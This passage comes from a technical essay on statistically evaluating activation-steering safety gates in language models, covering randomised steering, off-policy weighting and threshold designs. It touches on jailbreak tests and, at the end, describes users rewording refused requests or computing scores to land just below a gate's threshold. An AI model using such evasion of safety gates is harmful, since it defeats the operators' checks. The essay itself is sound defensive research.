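Levis and colleagues explain the first conflict by proposing that dopamine has a fast effect and a slow one. Right after a pulse, the mouse explores more, so it is less likely to go straight back to the same pose. Over a longer period, it learns to use the pose more often. The original data fit this account. When Markowitz and colleagues compared pulses with the random 25% of detections that got none, they found that behaviour became less predictable for some seconds after a pulse, while the increase in the target pose built up over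 minutes. A window of a few trials lasts only a few seconds, so it mostly captures the fast effect.

The second conflict comes from the control mice, in which the laser also increased use of the target pose. If an opportunity raises the odds of the pose by 20% in controls and by 10% in stimulated mice, the effect is positive in both groups, but the odds ratio is about 8% lower in the stimulated mice. Levis and colleagues attribute the controls' response to side effects of the laser. An error in the recorded availability or probabilities could also create an apparent effect in animals that can't respond to the light, so a result like this is a reason to check the logs.

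These opposing effects help explain why stimulation had so little visible effect on total use of a pose. The number of pulses also differed between mice, because those that naturally used the target pose more often could be stimulated more often. If a pulse immediately made the pose rarer, the mice that used it most would have had the largest drop, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

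The account is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the short-term effect than for the slow one. Random draws within each session identify the laser's short-term effect in each group. The reanalysis estimates the slow effect by comparing stimulated mice with controls when neither has had a recent opportunity. That comparison doesn't subtract the baseline from the sessions before stimulation, and most of the stimulated mice were bred with a gene that the controls lacked, so some of the difference may have existed from the start. The original study did subtract the baseline, so it is better evidence that the mice learned.

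Even the negative short-term result needs careful interpretation. Levis and colleagues advise caution about differences between groups in closed-loop experiments, because the two groups build up different histories of stimulation. The groups have the same history only on the first pulse.

### What carries over to language models?

Steering experiments on language models can also restrict treatment to certain states and assign it with known probabilities. Researchers could therefore fit the same statistical model to conversations in which a program steered a random share of flagged turns, with a judge's rating of a later reply as the outcome. No one appears to have done this yet.

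The difference between fast and slow effects may also matter for gates. A cap might make the next exchange worse, because the user dislikes the cooler tone, but make the conversation safer ten turns later. An analysis with a three-turn window would make the cap look harmful, while a trial that randomised whole conversations would also measure the later benefit.

Token-level gates are a poor fit for the method. A mouse can't repeat a pose on consecutive trials, so at most three trials in a window of five can be available. When three are available, the laser stays off for all of them in one case out of $4^3 = 64$. A gate may flag five tokens in a row, and if the program steers each with probability 0.9, all five go unsteered in only one case out of 100,000, which would leave almost no data for the comparison with no steering. Randomizing once per turn, or using a probability near 0.5, would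 work much better.

Several other differences favour language models:

- **Sample size.** Levis and colleagues had 40 mice, while an operator may have thousands of users. Corrections for small samples then matter less.
- **Resets.** Nobody can return a mouse's brain to its state before a pulse, whereas an engineer can often restore the model and branch from there.
- **Delay.** A closed-loop controller that reacts too slowly may do no better than one that ignores the brain's state, as *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* warns. In the mouse experiment, the software had to recognise a pose in three consecutive video frames, or about a tenth of a second, before it could trigger a pulse. A program can read the score and steer before the model computes anything further.

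The control group has no exact counterpart in models, because no version of a model receives the steering vector and is insensitive to it. The nearest substitute is a random vector of the same size. Unlike the laser in a control mouse, a random vector changes the model's computation, so comparing against it measures a somewhat different effect.

Slow effects in a model would also have a different cause from those in the mice. The mice learned, and their behaviour stayed changed after the pulses stopped. A model with fixed weights can't learn in that way from steering, and a new conversation normally starts afresh, so any lasting effect would have to come from the conversation so far, saved memory or the user.

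### Advice on designing experiments

In the longer version of their paper, Levis and colleagues recommend open-loop experiments, in which the laser may fire in any state, unless the question requires a closed loop. Researchers can use open-loop data to estimate the effects of actual stimulation patterns, rather than of opportunities for stimulation. The equivalent for a model would be to steer at random regardless of the score, which is easy in a sandbox but harder to justify on live traffic.

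If the experiment must be closed-loop, they recommend deciding at random whether to stimulate, with a probability of 0.5, each time the animal is available, because equal chances give the most information. They also suggest using many trials and few conditions. For a gate, a probability of 0.5 is suitable in a sandbox, but the earlier value of 0.9 is safer on live traffic.

Levis and colleagues advise against setting one animal's stimulation probability using data from the others. Some laboratories adjust the probabilities between sessions to give different groups a similar total dose, but this lets one animal's behaviour affect another's treatment. A team that lowered the steering probability for all users after a busy morning, to stay within a daily budget, would create the same problem. Levis and colleagues prefer a fixed probability, and they ask researchers to record it at every trial,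 especially if it changes.

For the analysis, they suggest a window of two to five trials. The analyst may divide the results by anything measured before the first decision in the window, but not by anything the treatments in the window could have changed. With a gate, for example, the analyst can ask whether steering works better in conversations that began with a high score. Splitting the results by the score halfway through the window would bring back the bias the method was meant to remove. They also recommend correcting for multiple tests when researchers choose several of these effects in advance as a study's main results. Otherwise, they see such analyses mainly as a source of hypotheses for later experiments.

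## Can a gate be evaluated from records made without it?

A randomised trial tests one or a few gates and can take weeks of traffic. An operator with thousands of recorded conversations may want to use them to estimate how a different gate would have performed. Estimating the results of one regime from data gathered under another is called off-policy evaluation. The records may come from a program that steered at random, from another gate, or from a model with no steering.

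### Reweighting the decisions

If a program steered at random, in some conversations it made the same decision at every point as the new gate would have, so those conversations went as they would have under the gate. Averaging the outcomes of these matching records gives the wrong answer, because some histories are more likely to match than others. A conversation with no flagged turns always matches, while one with two flagged turns matches only if both random decisions agree with the gate. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to the records that were less likely to match.

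The weight comes from writing out the probability of a whole record. This is a product of the chance of each new message and score, given everything before it, and the chance of each steering decision, given the history $h_t$. Switching to the new gate $d$ changes only the chances of the decisions. If we divide the record's probability under the new gate by its probability under the old rule, the messages and scores cancel, leaving

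$$W = \prod_t \frac{1\{a_t = d_t(h_t)\}}{P(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The numerator of the weight $W$ is 1 if the recorded decision matches the gate's and 0 otherwise. The average of $WY$ over the records estimates $E[Y(d)]$. The g-formula requires an estimate of how scores respond to steering, but the weights require only the steering probabilities, which a program can log.

The table applies this to 1,000 conversations from the two-turn example, in which the program tossed a fair coin at each flagged turn. The gate under evaluation steers every flagged turn.

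| Matching records | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Harm rate | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 250 | 1 | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Only second turn flagged | 125 | 2 | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Only first turn flagged | 200 | 2 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Both turns flagged | 25 | 4 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 600 | | 1,000 | | 205 |

The weighted harm rate is 20.5%, which is correct. The plain average over the 600 matching records is too low, at 17.5%, because conversations with a flagged second turn matched less often. The same 1,000 records also give the correct harm rate for never steering, 35%, when it is estimated from the conversations in which no coin came up "steer".

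Weighting still requires positivity, and records from a gate with a fixed threshold often lack it. The next section covers what can be learned from such records.

### The cost of length

If a fair coin decides whether to steer at each flagged point, a record with 3 flagged points matches a given rule one time in 8, and a record with 20 matches about one time in a million. With 20 points, few or no conversations contribute to the estimate, and each one that does has a weight of about a million.

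The effective sample size, roughly the number of records divided by the mean squared weight, is a useful measure of the damage. For $m$ fair coins the mean squared weight is $2^m$, so 10,000 conversations with ten flagged turns each carry about as much information as ten conversations run under the new gate.

If neither rule steers at unflagged tokens, only the flagged tokens affect whether a reply matches. A 300-token reply with three flagged tokens still matches one time in 8.

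More of the records are also usable when the old rule resembles the new one. If the program steered each flagged point with probability 0.9, about 12% of records with 20 flagged points match a gate that always steers. The same records are useless for evaluating a gate that never steers, since the chance that all 20 points went unsteered is one in $10^{20}$.

The problem is familiar in other fields. Loewinger and colleagues note that weights become unstable over long sequences, even when the experimenter knows every probability. They add that the instability is worse for rules that respond to the subject's state, because the standard ways of stabilising the weights mostly don't apply to them.

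### Shorter products and outcome models

The simplest remedy is to estimate the effect of running the gate over a short window, as in the mouse experiment. With fair coins and a three-turn window, no weight exceeds 8, but the estimate may differ from the effect of running the gate from the start.

**Per-decision weights** can evaluate the whole regime if the outcome adds up over turns, such as the number of harmful replies. A decision at turn 10 can't change the reply at turn 3, so the reply at turn 3 needs only the first three factors of the weight:

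$$E\Big[\sum_t Y_t(d)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t W_t\,Y_t\Big], \qquad W_t = \prod_{s \le t} \frac{1\{a_s = d_s(h_s)\}}{P(a_s \mid h_s)}.$$

This makes the estimates for early turns more precise, but not those for late turns. It doesn't help at all if a judge gives one rating to the whole conversation.

An **outcome model** predicts harm from the history and the decision. The analyst can fit it to every record, including those whose decisions differ from the new gate's, and then average its predictions under the gate's decisions, working back from the last turn to the first. The estimates usually vary much less than weighted ones, but they can be biased if the model is wrong.

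Wang and Tom explain why a good model is hard to find when there are several decisions. In their example, the final outcome depends linearly on the last measurement, but the correct model for the stage before is strongly nonlinear because the best treatment switches at some value of that measurement. An analyst who fits linear models at both stages will get the earlier one wrong. A gate's threshold creates the same kind of switch, so evaluating a fixed gate is difficult for the same reason.

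### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses weights to correct their errors. For a gate with one decision per prompt, with $x$ standing for everything known before the decision and $m(x, a)$ for the predicted harm, it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\, m(x_i, d(x_i)) + \frac{1\{a_i = d(x_i)\}}{P(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\big(y_i - m(x_i, a_i)\big)\right].$$

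The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. Suppose steering leads to harm on 19.4% of flagged prompts, as in the earlier example, and a fair coin flip determined which ones were steered. The table shows what happens if the model wrongly predicts 30%, or if the logged steering probability is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| Error | Model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
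|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong model | 30.0% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong probability | 19.4% | 12.1% | 19.4% |
| Both wrong | 30.0% | 12.1% | 23.4% |

When a program logs the true probabilities, the weights are already correct, so adding a model mainly improves precision, and the gain may be modest. In this example, a model that perfectly separated risky prompts from safe ones would reduce the variance by about a sixth, because chance would still largely determine whether a given risky prompt leads to harm.

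With several decisions, the analyst needs a model for each stage and corrects each model with the weights up to that stage. Loewinger and colleagues derive such an estimator for two time points, for use when the treatment probabilities are unknown. But over 20 flagged turns, hardly any record matches the gate's decisions throughout, so the analyst has almost no data for correcting the later models, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the models.

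### Reweighting the text

Records from an unsteered model contain no steering, so none of these weights can evaluate a gate from them. Language models allow a second method, derived below from standard importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. No published study appears to have used this method to evaluate a gate from ungated records.

Steering affects a reply only by changing the probabilities of the next token. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write this out for vectors added just before the model computes those probabilities, but it is true of steering at any layer. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, with or without a gate. An engineer can therefore take a recorded reply, run it through the model with the gate switched on, and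 read off the probability that the gated model would have given each recorded token. The weight is the ratio of the two products:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{gate}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{none}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the reply before token $t$. Suppose a single token determines whether a reply is harmful, and the harmful token has a 60% probability without the gate and 30% with it. Among 100 ungated replies, about 60 are harmful, and each gets a weight of $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The other 40 each get a weight of $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. The weighted counts are 30 and 70, so the ungated replies give an estimated harm rate of 30% with the gate.

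This works even for a gate with a fixed threshold, whose steering decisions violate positivity. The weights are based on texts rather than steering decisions, so they only require that the ungated model had some chance of writing anything the gated model might write.

The method is most useful for recorded conversations with real people, which can't be run again. The probability of each user message, given the text so far, is the same with and without the gate, so it cancels from the ratio and the analyst doesn't have to model the users. A replay keeps the same user messages whatever the gate does. Weighting instead gives more influence to conversations in which the model happened to reply as the gated model would have, so the estimate reflects users' real reactions to those replies.

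### When is the weight valid?

The first condition is **full support**, which means the original sampler could have produced every token the gated model might produce. A language model gives every token some probability, but many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability such as 95%. If an unsteered model would begin a reply with "Sure" 97% of the time, a top-p sampler at 95% always begins it that way. The records then contain no refusals, so no weighting of them can estimate how often the gated model would have refused. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned off this kind of truncation for the same reason in their training experiments in *Stale but Stable*. Greedy decoding is even worse, because it allows only one reply to each prompt.

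The second condition is **exact reproduction** of the model. The denominator must be the probability that the original sampler used, at the original temperature. Two programs running the same model weights can compute different values for it. Besides the numerical differences described earlier, Yang, Shi and colleagues name low-level code and the way some models route tokens among their parts as causes. Lu and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy between two software libraries, one of which consistently gave evaluation results 2–3% worse than the other. Small errors matter because the importance weight is the product of the ratios for every token. If each ratio is too high by 0.1%, the weight is too high by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 tokens. Logging each token's probability during generation gives the correct denominator, but the numerator should still be computed with the same software.

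Finally, **users must respond only to the text**. This fails if the gate noticeably slows replies, or if the interface shows users that a safeguard has been triggered. It also fails if another part of the system reads the activations, such as a monitor that ends a conversation when a score based on them gets too high, because steering could then affect the conversation without changing the text.

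One check is whether the weights average about 1. If the average is far below 1, the records lack texts that the gated model would often write, either because the sampler excluded them or because the ungated model writes them too rarely for them to have appeared.

### How quickly do the weights grow?

Suppose that steering changes each token's probability only slightly, so that each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. The mean of the squared ratio is $(1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01$, and over $T$ independent tokens

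$$E[W^2] = 1.01^T.$$

| Tokens | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 300 | 20 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | Less than 1 |

After 1,000 tokens, the typical weight is below 0.01, and extremely rare replies with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. A sample of 10,000 replies will probably miss them.

Real steering is less even than this. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on adding vectors to activations, recorded the probabilities of about 500,000 tokens of ordinary web text with and without a vector that made a model talk about weddings. The average change in log-probability for each distinct token roughly followed a bell curve with heavy tails, and the largest increases were mostly for wedding-related words. A few tokens may therefore account for much of the variance in the weights.

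A gate that seldom acts is easier to evaluate from records made without it, because every token before its first intervention has a ratio of exactly 1. If the gate decides once per prompt, all replies to unflagged prompts have a weight of 1. Once a token-level gate has acted, however, later unflagged tokens can have ratios slightly different from 1, because the model's cache still carries the effects of the steering.

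The mean squared weight can also make harm look harder to estimate than it is. Suppose the first token decides between refusing and giving a harmful answer, and a gate raises the chance of refusal from 1% to 90%. In 10,000 ungated records, about 100 replies are refusals with a weight of 90, and the rest are harmful answers with a weight of about 0.1. The effective sample size is about 120. But the estimated harm rate depends only on the harmful answers, which are plentiful and have small weights, so the estimate of 10% has a margin of error of 0.02 points. Estimating the refusal rate directly from the 100 refusals gives 90% with a margin of about 18 points.

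Ungated records generally contain many examples of the replies that a gate makes rarer and few of those it makes more common. They are therefore better for measuring the harm a gate removes than the damage it introduces, such as garbled text or needless refusals. For long replies, random variation in the ratios can still make both estimates unreliable.

### Published uses of token-probability weights

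The closest published use estimates how often an ordinary model gives very rare harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions under greedy decoding, but gave at least one to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times.

Sampling that often takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues steered the model to make it less safe, sampled from the steered version, and reweighted the replies to match the unsteered model. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per question while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

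Evaluating a safety gate from ungated records would mean reweighting from the unsteered model to the steered one, the reverse of what Angell and colleagues did. But in both cases the samples come from the less safe version of the model, where harm is common, and the estimate is for the safer version. Their result is therefore encouraging for gates, although they could choose steering that kept the weights stable, which an operator with old records can't do.

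They kept the weights stable in two ways. One was to steer only the first tokens of a reply and let the ordinary model finish it, so only those tokens contributed to the weight. The other was to mix some of the ordinary model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token. If the ordinary model's share is 10%, no single ratio can exceed 10. To choose the steering strength and these other settings, they generated replies under randomly chosen settings and scored each candidate on the same replies, with one pass through the model per reply. Comparing many gates on one set of records would work in much the same way.

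The discussion so far covers single replies. For conversations, Angell and colleagues give the corresponding product of ratios and propose using a simulated user to supply the messages, but they leave this to future work. An operator with real conversations wouldn't need the simulated user, but the products would be much longer than for single replies. In a 3,000-token conversation, the method is realistic only for a gate that changes a small fraction of the tokens.

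A second use is in training. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) steered a model along several directions to get more varied solutions to each problem, then trained the unsteered model on the results. They weighted each token by the capped ratio of its unsteered to its steered probability, and sampled without top-p truncation. Average accuracy on six visual mathematics benchmarks was 5.4 points higher than with the standard training method, though this doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

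Their weights would be unsuitable for evaluating a gate, because a separate ratio for each token ignores that steering also changes the text that precedes later tokens. Entesari and colleagues identify this indirect effect as the part that is hard to estimate from samples.

Capping the weights can also distort the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes capping as accepting a small bias in return for limited variance, which may be a reasonable trade-off in training. But in the refusal example, a maximum weight of 10 would reduce the estimated refusal rate from 90% to 10%.

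### When the log omits a reason for steering

Reweighting decisions also depends on sequential randomisation, which fails when people steer for unrecorded reasons. Suppose a trust-and-safety team steered half of all flagged turns by hand. The recorded frequencies might match those in the two-turn example, but the team may have picked the more dangerous conversations.

The records still limit what the harm rate could have been. For example, the team steered half of the flagged second turns, and 40% of those it steered ended in harm. If it had steered the other half too, anywhere from none to all of that half might have ended in harm. The harm rate with steering at every flagged second turn is therefore between $0.5 \times 40\% = 20\%$ and $0.5 \times 40\% + 50\% = 70\%$.

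In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) extend this reasoning to several decisions. They find the best and worst cases for the last decision, use those as the outcomes of the decision before, and continue back to the start. The first turn in the example works the same way. After a steered first turn, 20% of second turns were flagged, so if every flagged first turn were steered, the rate would be between 10% and 60%. Combining the two turns gives the limits in the table.

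| Rule | If coin tosses decided | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every flagged turn | 20.5% | 13.0% | 43.0% |
| Never steer | 35.0% | 17.5% | 53.8% |

Alvarez and Ferrando prove that such bounds are sharp, meaning that the same records and assumptions can't justify a narrower range. The bounds also don't require the analyst to guess how strong the hidden cause is, as many other methods do. But the two ranges overlap so much that the records can't show whether steering helps. This is always true with a single yes-or-no decision and outcome, because the bounds on the difference between steering and not steering then span 100 points and include zero.

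The theory also assumes that the hidden cause is short-lived. It may affect the current decision and what happens next, but it has no direct effect on later turns. A reviewer's reaction to the tone of one message might qualify, but suspicion about an account usually doesn't, because the user's intent lasts for the whole conversation. Alvarez and Ferrando also treat the recorded frequencies as exact, so a real analysis would have to widen the bounds for sampling error.

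They also offer a cautious way to choose a rule, by picking the decision with the best worst case at each point. In the example, this means steering a flagged second turn, which has a worst case of 70% harm, compared with 80% for leaving it alone. However, this method tends to favour whatever the team already did most often, because the range for the more common decision is narrower. If the team had steered only 30% of those turns, with the same harm rates in each group, the worst cases would be 82% for steering and 72% for leaving the turn alone, so the method would select leaving it alone.

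### Choosing the best of many gates

Evaluation often leads to a search for the best gate. Backward induction finds it by starting with the last decision, as Murphy's work on treatment regimes proposed. In the two-turn example, suppose that each use of steering does as much damage as 15 points of harm. Steering a flagged second turn is still worthwhile, since the total loss is $40 + 15 = 55$ points instead of 60. Given that choice, steering a flagged first turn leads to a loss of

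$$0.2 \times 55 + 0.8 \times 10 + 15 = 34 \text{ points},$$

while leaving it alone leads to $0.5 \times 55 + 0.5 \times 10 = 32.5$. The best gate therefore acts only at the second turn.

Backward induction needs a good estimate of the outcome at every stage, which is hard to get for token-level gates. Researchers usually try a grid of settings instead and keep the best. Lu and colleagues did this for activation capping, using the same tests to choose the setting and to report its results. Their grid combined four thresholds (the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the recorded projections) with three widths of layer range and a series of positions in the model.

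The best setting found by such a search owes its measured harm rate partly to chance. Suppose there were ten positions, and so 120 settings, each with a true harm rate of 30%. On 1,100 jailbreaks, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 120 measured rates would be about 3.5 points too low on average, so the best setting would seem to have a harm rate of about 26.5%. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the settings were tested on the same jailbreaks and neighbouring settings behave alike.

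A bias of that size can't explain the main result, a fall of nearly 60% from rates of 65% or more. It could easily explain the slight improvements on some benchmarks, which had as few as 171 problems. The finding that the winning setting caused no loss of performance is also weaker than it would have been if that setting had been chosen in advance. Lu and colleagues then checked the winning setting in several long conversations, which are useful for spotting failures but too few to measure a rate.

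Choosing among gates from weighted records is riskier, because some estimates are much noisier than others. A gate that rarely matches the records might have an effective sample size of 50 and a standard error of about 6.5 points. Among 120 equally good gates with errors that large, the luckiest would look about 17 points better than it is. A search that picks the lowest estimated harm rate will therefore tend to choose gates with the noisiest estimates. Ranking gates by the upper end of the confidence interval for harm reduces this tendency.

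The standard protection against this bias is sample splitting, in which the researcher chooses the gate on one half of the data and reports its performance on the other. With 550 jailbreaks in each half, the reported rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 3, a small loss of precision for removing the bias. The researcher can also swap the halves, repeat the choice and average the two results, but the average then describes the selection procedure more than any one gate.

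Related cases must stay in the same half, just as they belong in one cluster when computing standard errors. A random split of the capping jailbreaks could put the same character in both halves, and a gate that happened to suit that character would look good in both. Splitting by character would prevent this, and records of real conversations should be split by user. The second half also stops being an independent test once a team uses it to make choices, for example by adjusting the threshold after a disappointing result and testing again on the same half.

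## What can be learned when the gate is a fixed threshold?

If a gate steers every prompt that scores above 0.5 and no others, its records never contain both steered and unsteered prompts at the same score. Positivity therefore fails at every score, and weighting the steering decisions can't help. Token-probability weights avoid the problem, but they are practical only for gates that change few tokens. The records do allow one useful comparison, between prompts just above and just below the threshold.

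### Why adjustment can't fill the gap

An analyst can still get an estimate by putting the score into a regression. The regression fits a line to the unsteered prompts and extends it past the threshold to predict what would have happened without steering. Suppose unsteered harm is 10% at a score of 0.3 and 20% at 0.4. The line then predicts 70% at 0.9. If unsteered harm actually levels off at 40%, the regression overstates the reduction from steering by 30 percentage points, and data from below the threshold can't reveal the error. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, point out that adding more variables can make an estimate more precise, but can't replace the missing comparison without strong assumptions.

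Adjusting for the full activation is worse than adjusting for the score alone. The program computes the score from the activation, so the activation also determines the decision exactly. A steered prompt with a score of 0.51 has close unsteered neighbours at 0.49, but hardly any two prompts are close in all 4,096 numbers of an activation, so the regression has to extrapolate in thousands of directions at once.

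In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues steered three language models to write replies with more or less of some quality, such as insults. They counted a reply as treated if it was in the top fifth for that quality and untreated if it was in the bottom fifth. Steering also changed other features of the replies, so they wanted to adjust for each reply's embedding, a vector that summarises its text. But the embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly, which left no comparable treated and untreated replies.

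To address this, they first remove information about the treatment from the embedding. They use a statistical model to predict each coordinate from the treatment alone, then keep only the residual. A simpler version drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most. In simulations with a true effect of 5, estimates that adjusted for the full embeddings were wrong by about 4 on average. The coordinate-by-coordinate version reduced the error to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on the language model, and the simpler version reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2.

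These simulations favour the method because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the treatment and the cleaned embeddings, so the discarded information could affect the outcome only through the treatment. The coordinate-by-coordinate version also failed for some qualities that steering barely changed, with an average error of 379 for one model.

For a gate, this remedy would discard the confounder, because the harmfulness score is the information that reveals the gate's decision. An analyst who removed the score would again be comparing risky prompts with safe ones. Feldman and colleagues prove that the error in their estimate is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures the differences that remain between the groups after adjustment and $L$ measures how strongly those differences affect the outcome. With a gate, $\delta$ would include the difference in risk.

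### Comparing prompts on either side of the threshold

The usual method for fixed thresholds is regression discontinuity, which Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960. Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, give an example from Japan, where people whose fasting blood sugar crosses 110 mg/dL at a yearly checkup get a diagnosis of pre-diabetes and follow-up care. People just below and just above this threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it get the diagnosis. Such thresholds are common in clinical guidelines, and *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) recommends the method as a complement to randomised trials.

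If $s$ is the score and $c$ the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid s=c] = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y\mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y\mid s].$$

The first limit approaches the threshold from above, where the program steers, and the second from below, where it doesn't. The formula requires that the average outcome with steering and the average outcome without it both be continuous in the score at $c$. There must also be prompts with scores close to $c$.

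In the following example, the probability of harm without steering is 0.8 times the prompt's score, so a prompt scoring 0.5 leads to harm 40% of the time. Steering halves the probability of harm, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Score | Harm without steering | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.45 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.45–0.50 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.50–0.55 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.55–0.60 | 46% | 23% |

A line extended through the two lower groups reaches 40% at the threshold, and one extended through the two upper groups reaches 20%. The difference of 20 points is the true effect there. Comparing only the two groups nearest the threshold gives 17 points, because risk rises with the score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the harm rate is 30% for all steered replies and 20% for all unsteered replies, so comparing the two would make steering appear to increase harm.

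The estimate applies only at the threshold. In this example, the jump at 0.5 is 20 points, but steering prevents 30 points of harm among all flagged prompts. If steering stopped working for scores above 0.8, perhaps because those prompts are skilful attacks, the effect among flagged prompts would fall to 15.6 points and the jump would stay the same. An operator who cares most about catastrophic requests would learn little from the jump, because a good gate gives such requests scores far above the threshold.

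The jump is more useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. If each use of steering does as much damage as 15 points of harm, and steering reduces harm by 20 points at the threshold, the operator should lower the threshold a little and measure again. Cattaneo and Titiunik also describe designs in which different groups face different thresholds, so the effect can be estimated at several scores.

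### A precedent from content moderation

The closest real use of the method is a study of Facebook comments, which a classifier scores for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds to analyse 412 million comments, partly because a randomised experiment would have left some harmful content in place. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) similarly used the cut-offs of a machine-learning score that flags Wikipedia edits for moderators.

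For each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted how many of the user's later comments the platform hid or deleted. For users with no recent violations, deletion lowered this count over the next week by 0.12, from an average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. Hiding had no detectable effect.

User reports and other systems also affected which comments the platform removed, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by less than 100 percentage points. The analysis therefore divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion, an approach called a fuzzy design. A gate would need the same correction if staff could override it. The result also depends on what happens to comments just below the threshold. Facebook normally hides them, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than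 with no action.

### What should appear at CAST's threshold?

No published study appears to have applied regression discontinuity to an activation gate, so the applications to CAST here and to capping below are derived from the standard theory. CAST adds its whole vector when a prompt meets the condition, so outcomes should jump at the threshold if the vector affects them. For Hermes 2 Pro, the analyst would compare prompts with similarities just below 0.048, which CAST steers, with those just above it.

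The design is most useful for outcomes that re-running the model can't reproduce, such as whether users rephrase a harmful request after a refusal. Re-running the model on the recorded prompts without steering can still help, because if its replies change smoothly across the threshold, continuity is more plausible for the later outcomes too.

The main practical difficulty is that few prompts score near the threshold. Lee and colleagues chose CAST's thresholds to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the better a gate separates them, the fewer borderline cases there are. The threshold comparison also requires fitting sloping lines, which takes about four times as many prompts as comparing two averages. To detect a fall in harm from 40% to 20%, a randomised trial needs about 160 prompts, while the threshold comparison needs about 650, all with scores close to the threshold.

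Some of a gate's worst mistakes may occur away from the threshold. Sheng and colleagues plotted CAST's scores on Llama 3.1 8B and found that most problems from two mathematics benchmarks fell on the side that triggers refusal, which supports their explanation for CAST's zero accuracy on those benchmarks. The jump at the threshold would reflect this damage only if many of those problems scored close to the threshold.

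### Capping needs a change of slope

Capping's push starts from zero at the threshold, so a projection just below $\tau$ gets almost the same treatment as one just above it. There should be no jump in outcomes, however well the cap works. For a projection $a$ and a direction of length one, the push is

$$b(a) = \max(\tau - a,\ 0).$$

The treatment's slope changes from $-1$ below the threshold to 0 above it. Economists use a regression kink design for treatments of this form. In an example from *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), unemployment benefit is a fixed percentage of past earnings up to a maximum, where it stops rising but doesn't jump. If the length of unemployment would otherwise change smoothly with past earnings, a sudden change in its slope at that point reveals the effect of the benefit. *A Unified Framework for Identification and Inference of Local Treatment Effects*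 (2025) formally requires that a known rule set the treatment and that the rule be continuous with a kink at a known point.

For capping, let $m(a)$ be the average outcome among replies whose projection was $a$ before the program changed it. The effect of a small push, per unit of push, is then

$$\frac{m'(\tau^+) - m'(\tau^-)}{b'(\tau^+) - b'(\tau^-)} = m'(\tau^+) - m'(\tau^-),$$

where $m'(\tau^+)$ and $m'(\tau^-)$ are the slopes just above and just below the threshold. The denominator is $0 - (-1) = 1$. Suppose that without a cap, harm is 30% at $\tau$ and rises by 4 points for each unit that the projection falls, and that each unit of push removes 3 points. With the cap, harm rises by only 1 point per unit below $\tau$. The slope is $-4$ above the threshold and $-1$ below it, and the difference of $-3$ is the effect of one unit of push.

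Changes of slope are hard to measure. If the projections are spread evenly within one unit of $\tau$ on each side, detecting this effect takes about 88,000 replies, whereas a randomised comparison of no push with a one-unit push would take about 7,300. The estimate from the change of slope also describes only tiny pushes to replies that are barely below the threshold. Since $\tau$ is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, there would be plenty of data near it, but mostly from conversations in which little was wrong.

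The published version of capping creates a further problem because it acts at every token and at several layers. Most replies will probably contain some projections above $\tau$ and some below it. When the analyst averages them over a reply, the total push changes gradually with the average projection, and the kink disappears. The kink design would suit a simpler cap that acts once per reply. Neither design can evaluate DSAS, because its strength varies smoothly with the activation, without a jump or a kink.

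### What if users aim for the threshold?

Cattaneo and Titiunik consider precise manipulation of the score to be the most important threat to regression discontinuity designs. A user who keeps rewording a refused request until it works may end up just below the threshold. If the model's weights and the gate are public, an attacker can compute the score directly.

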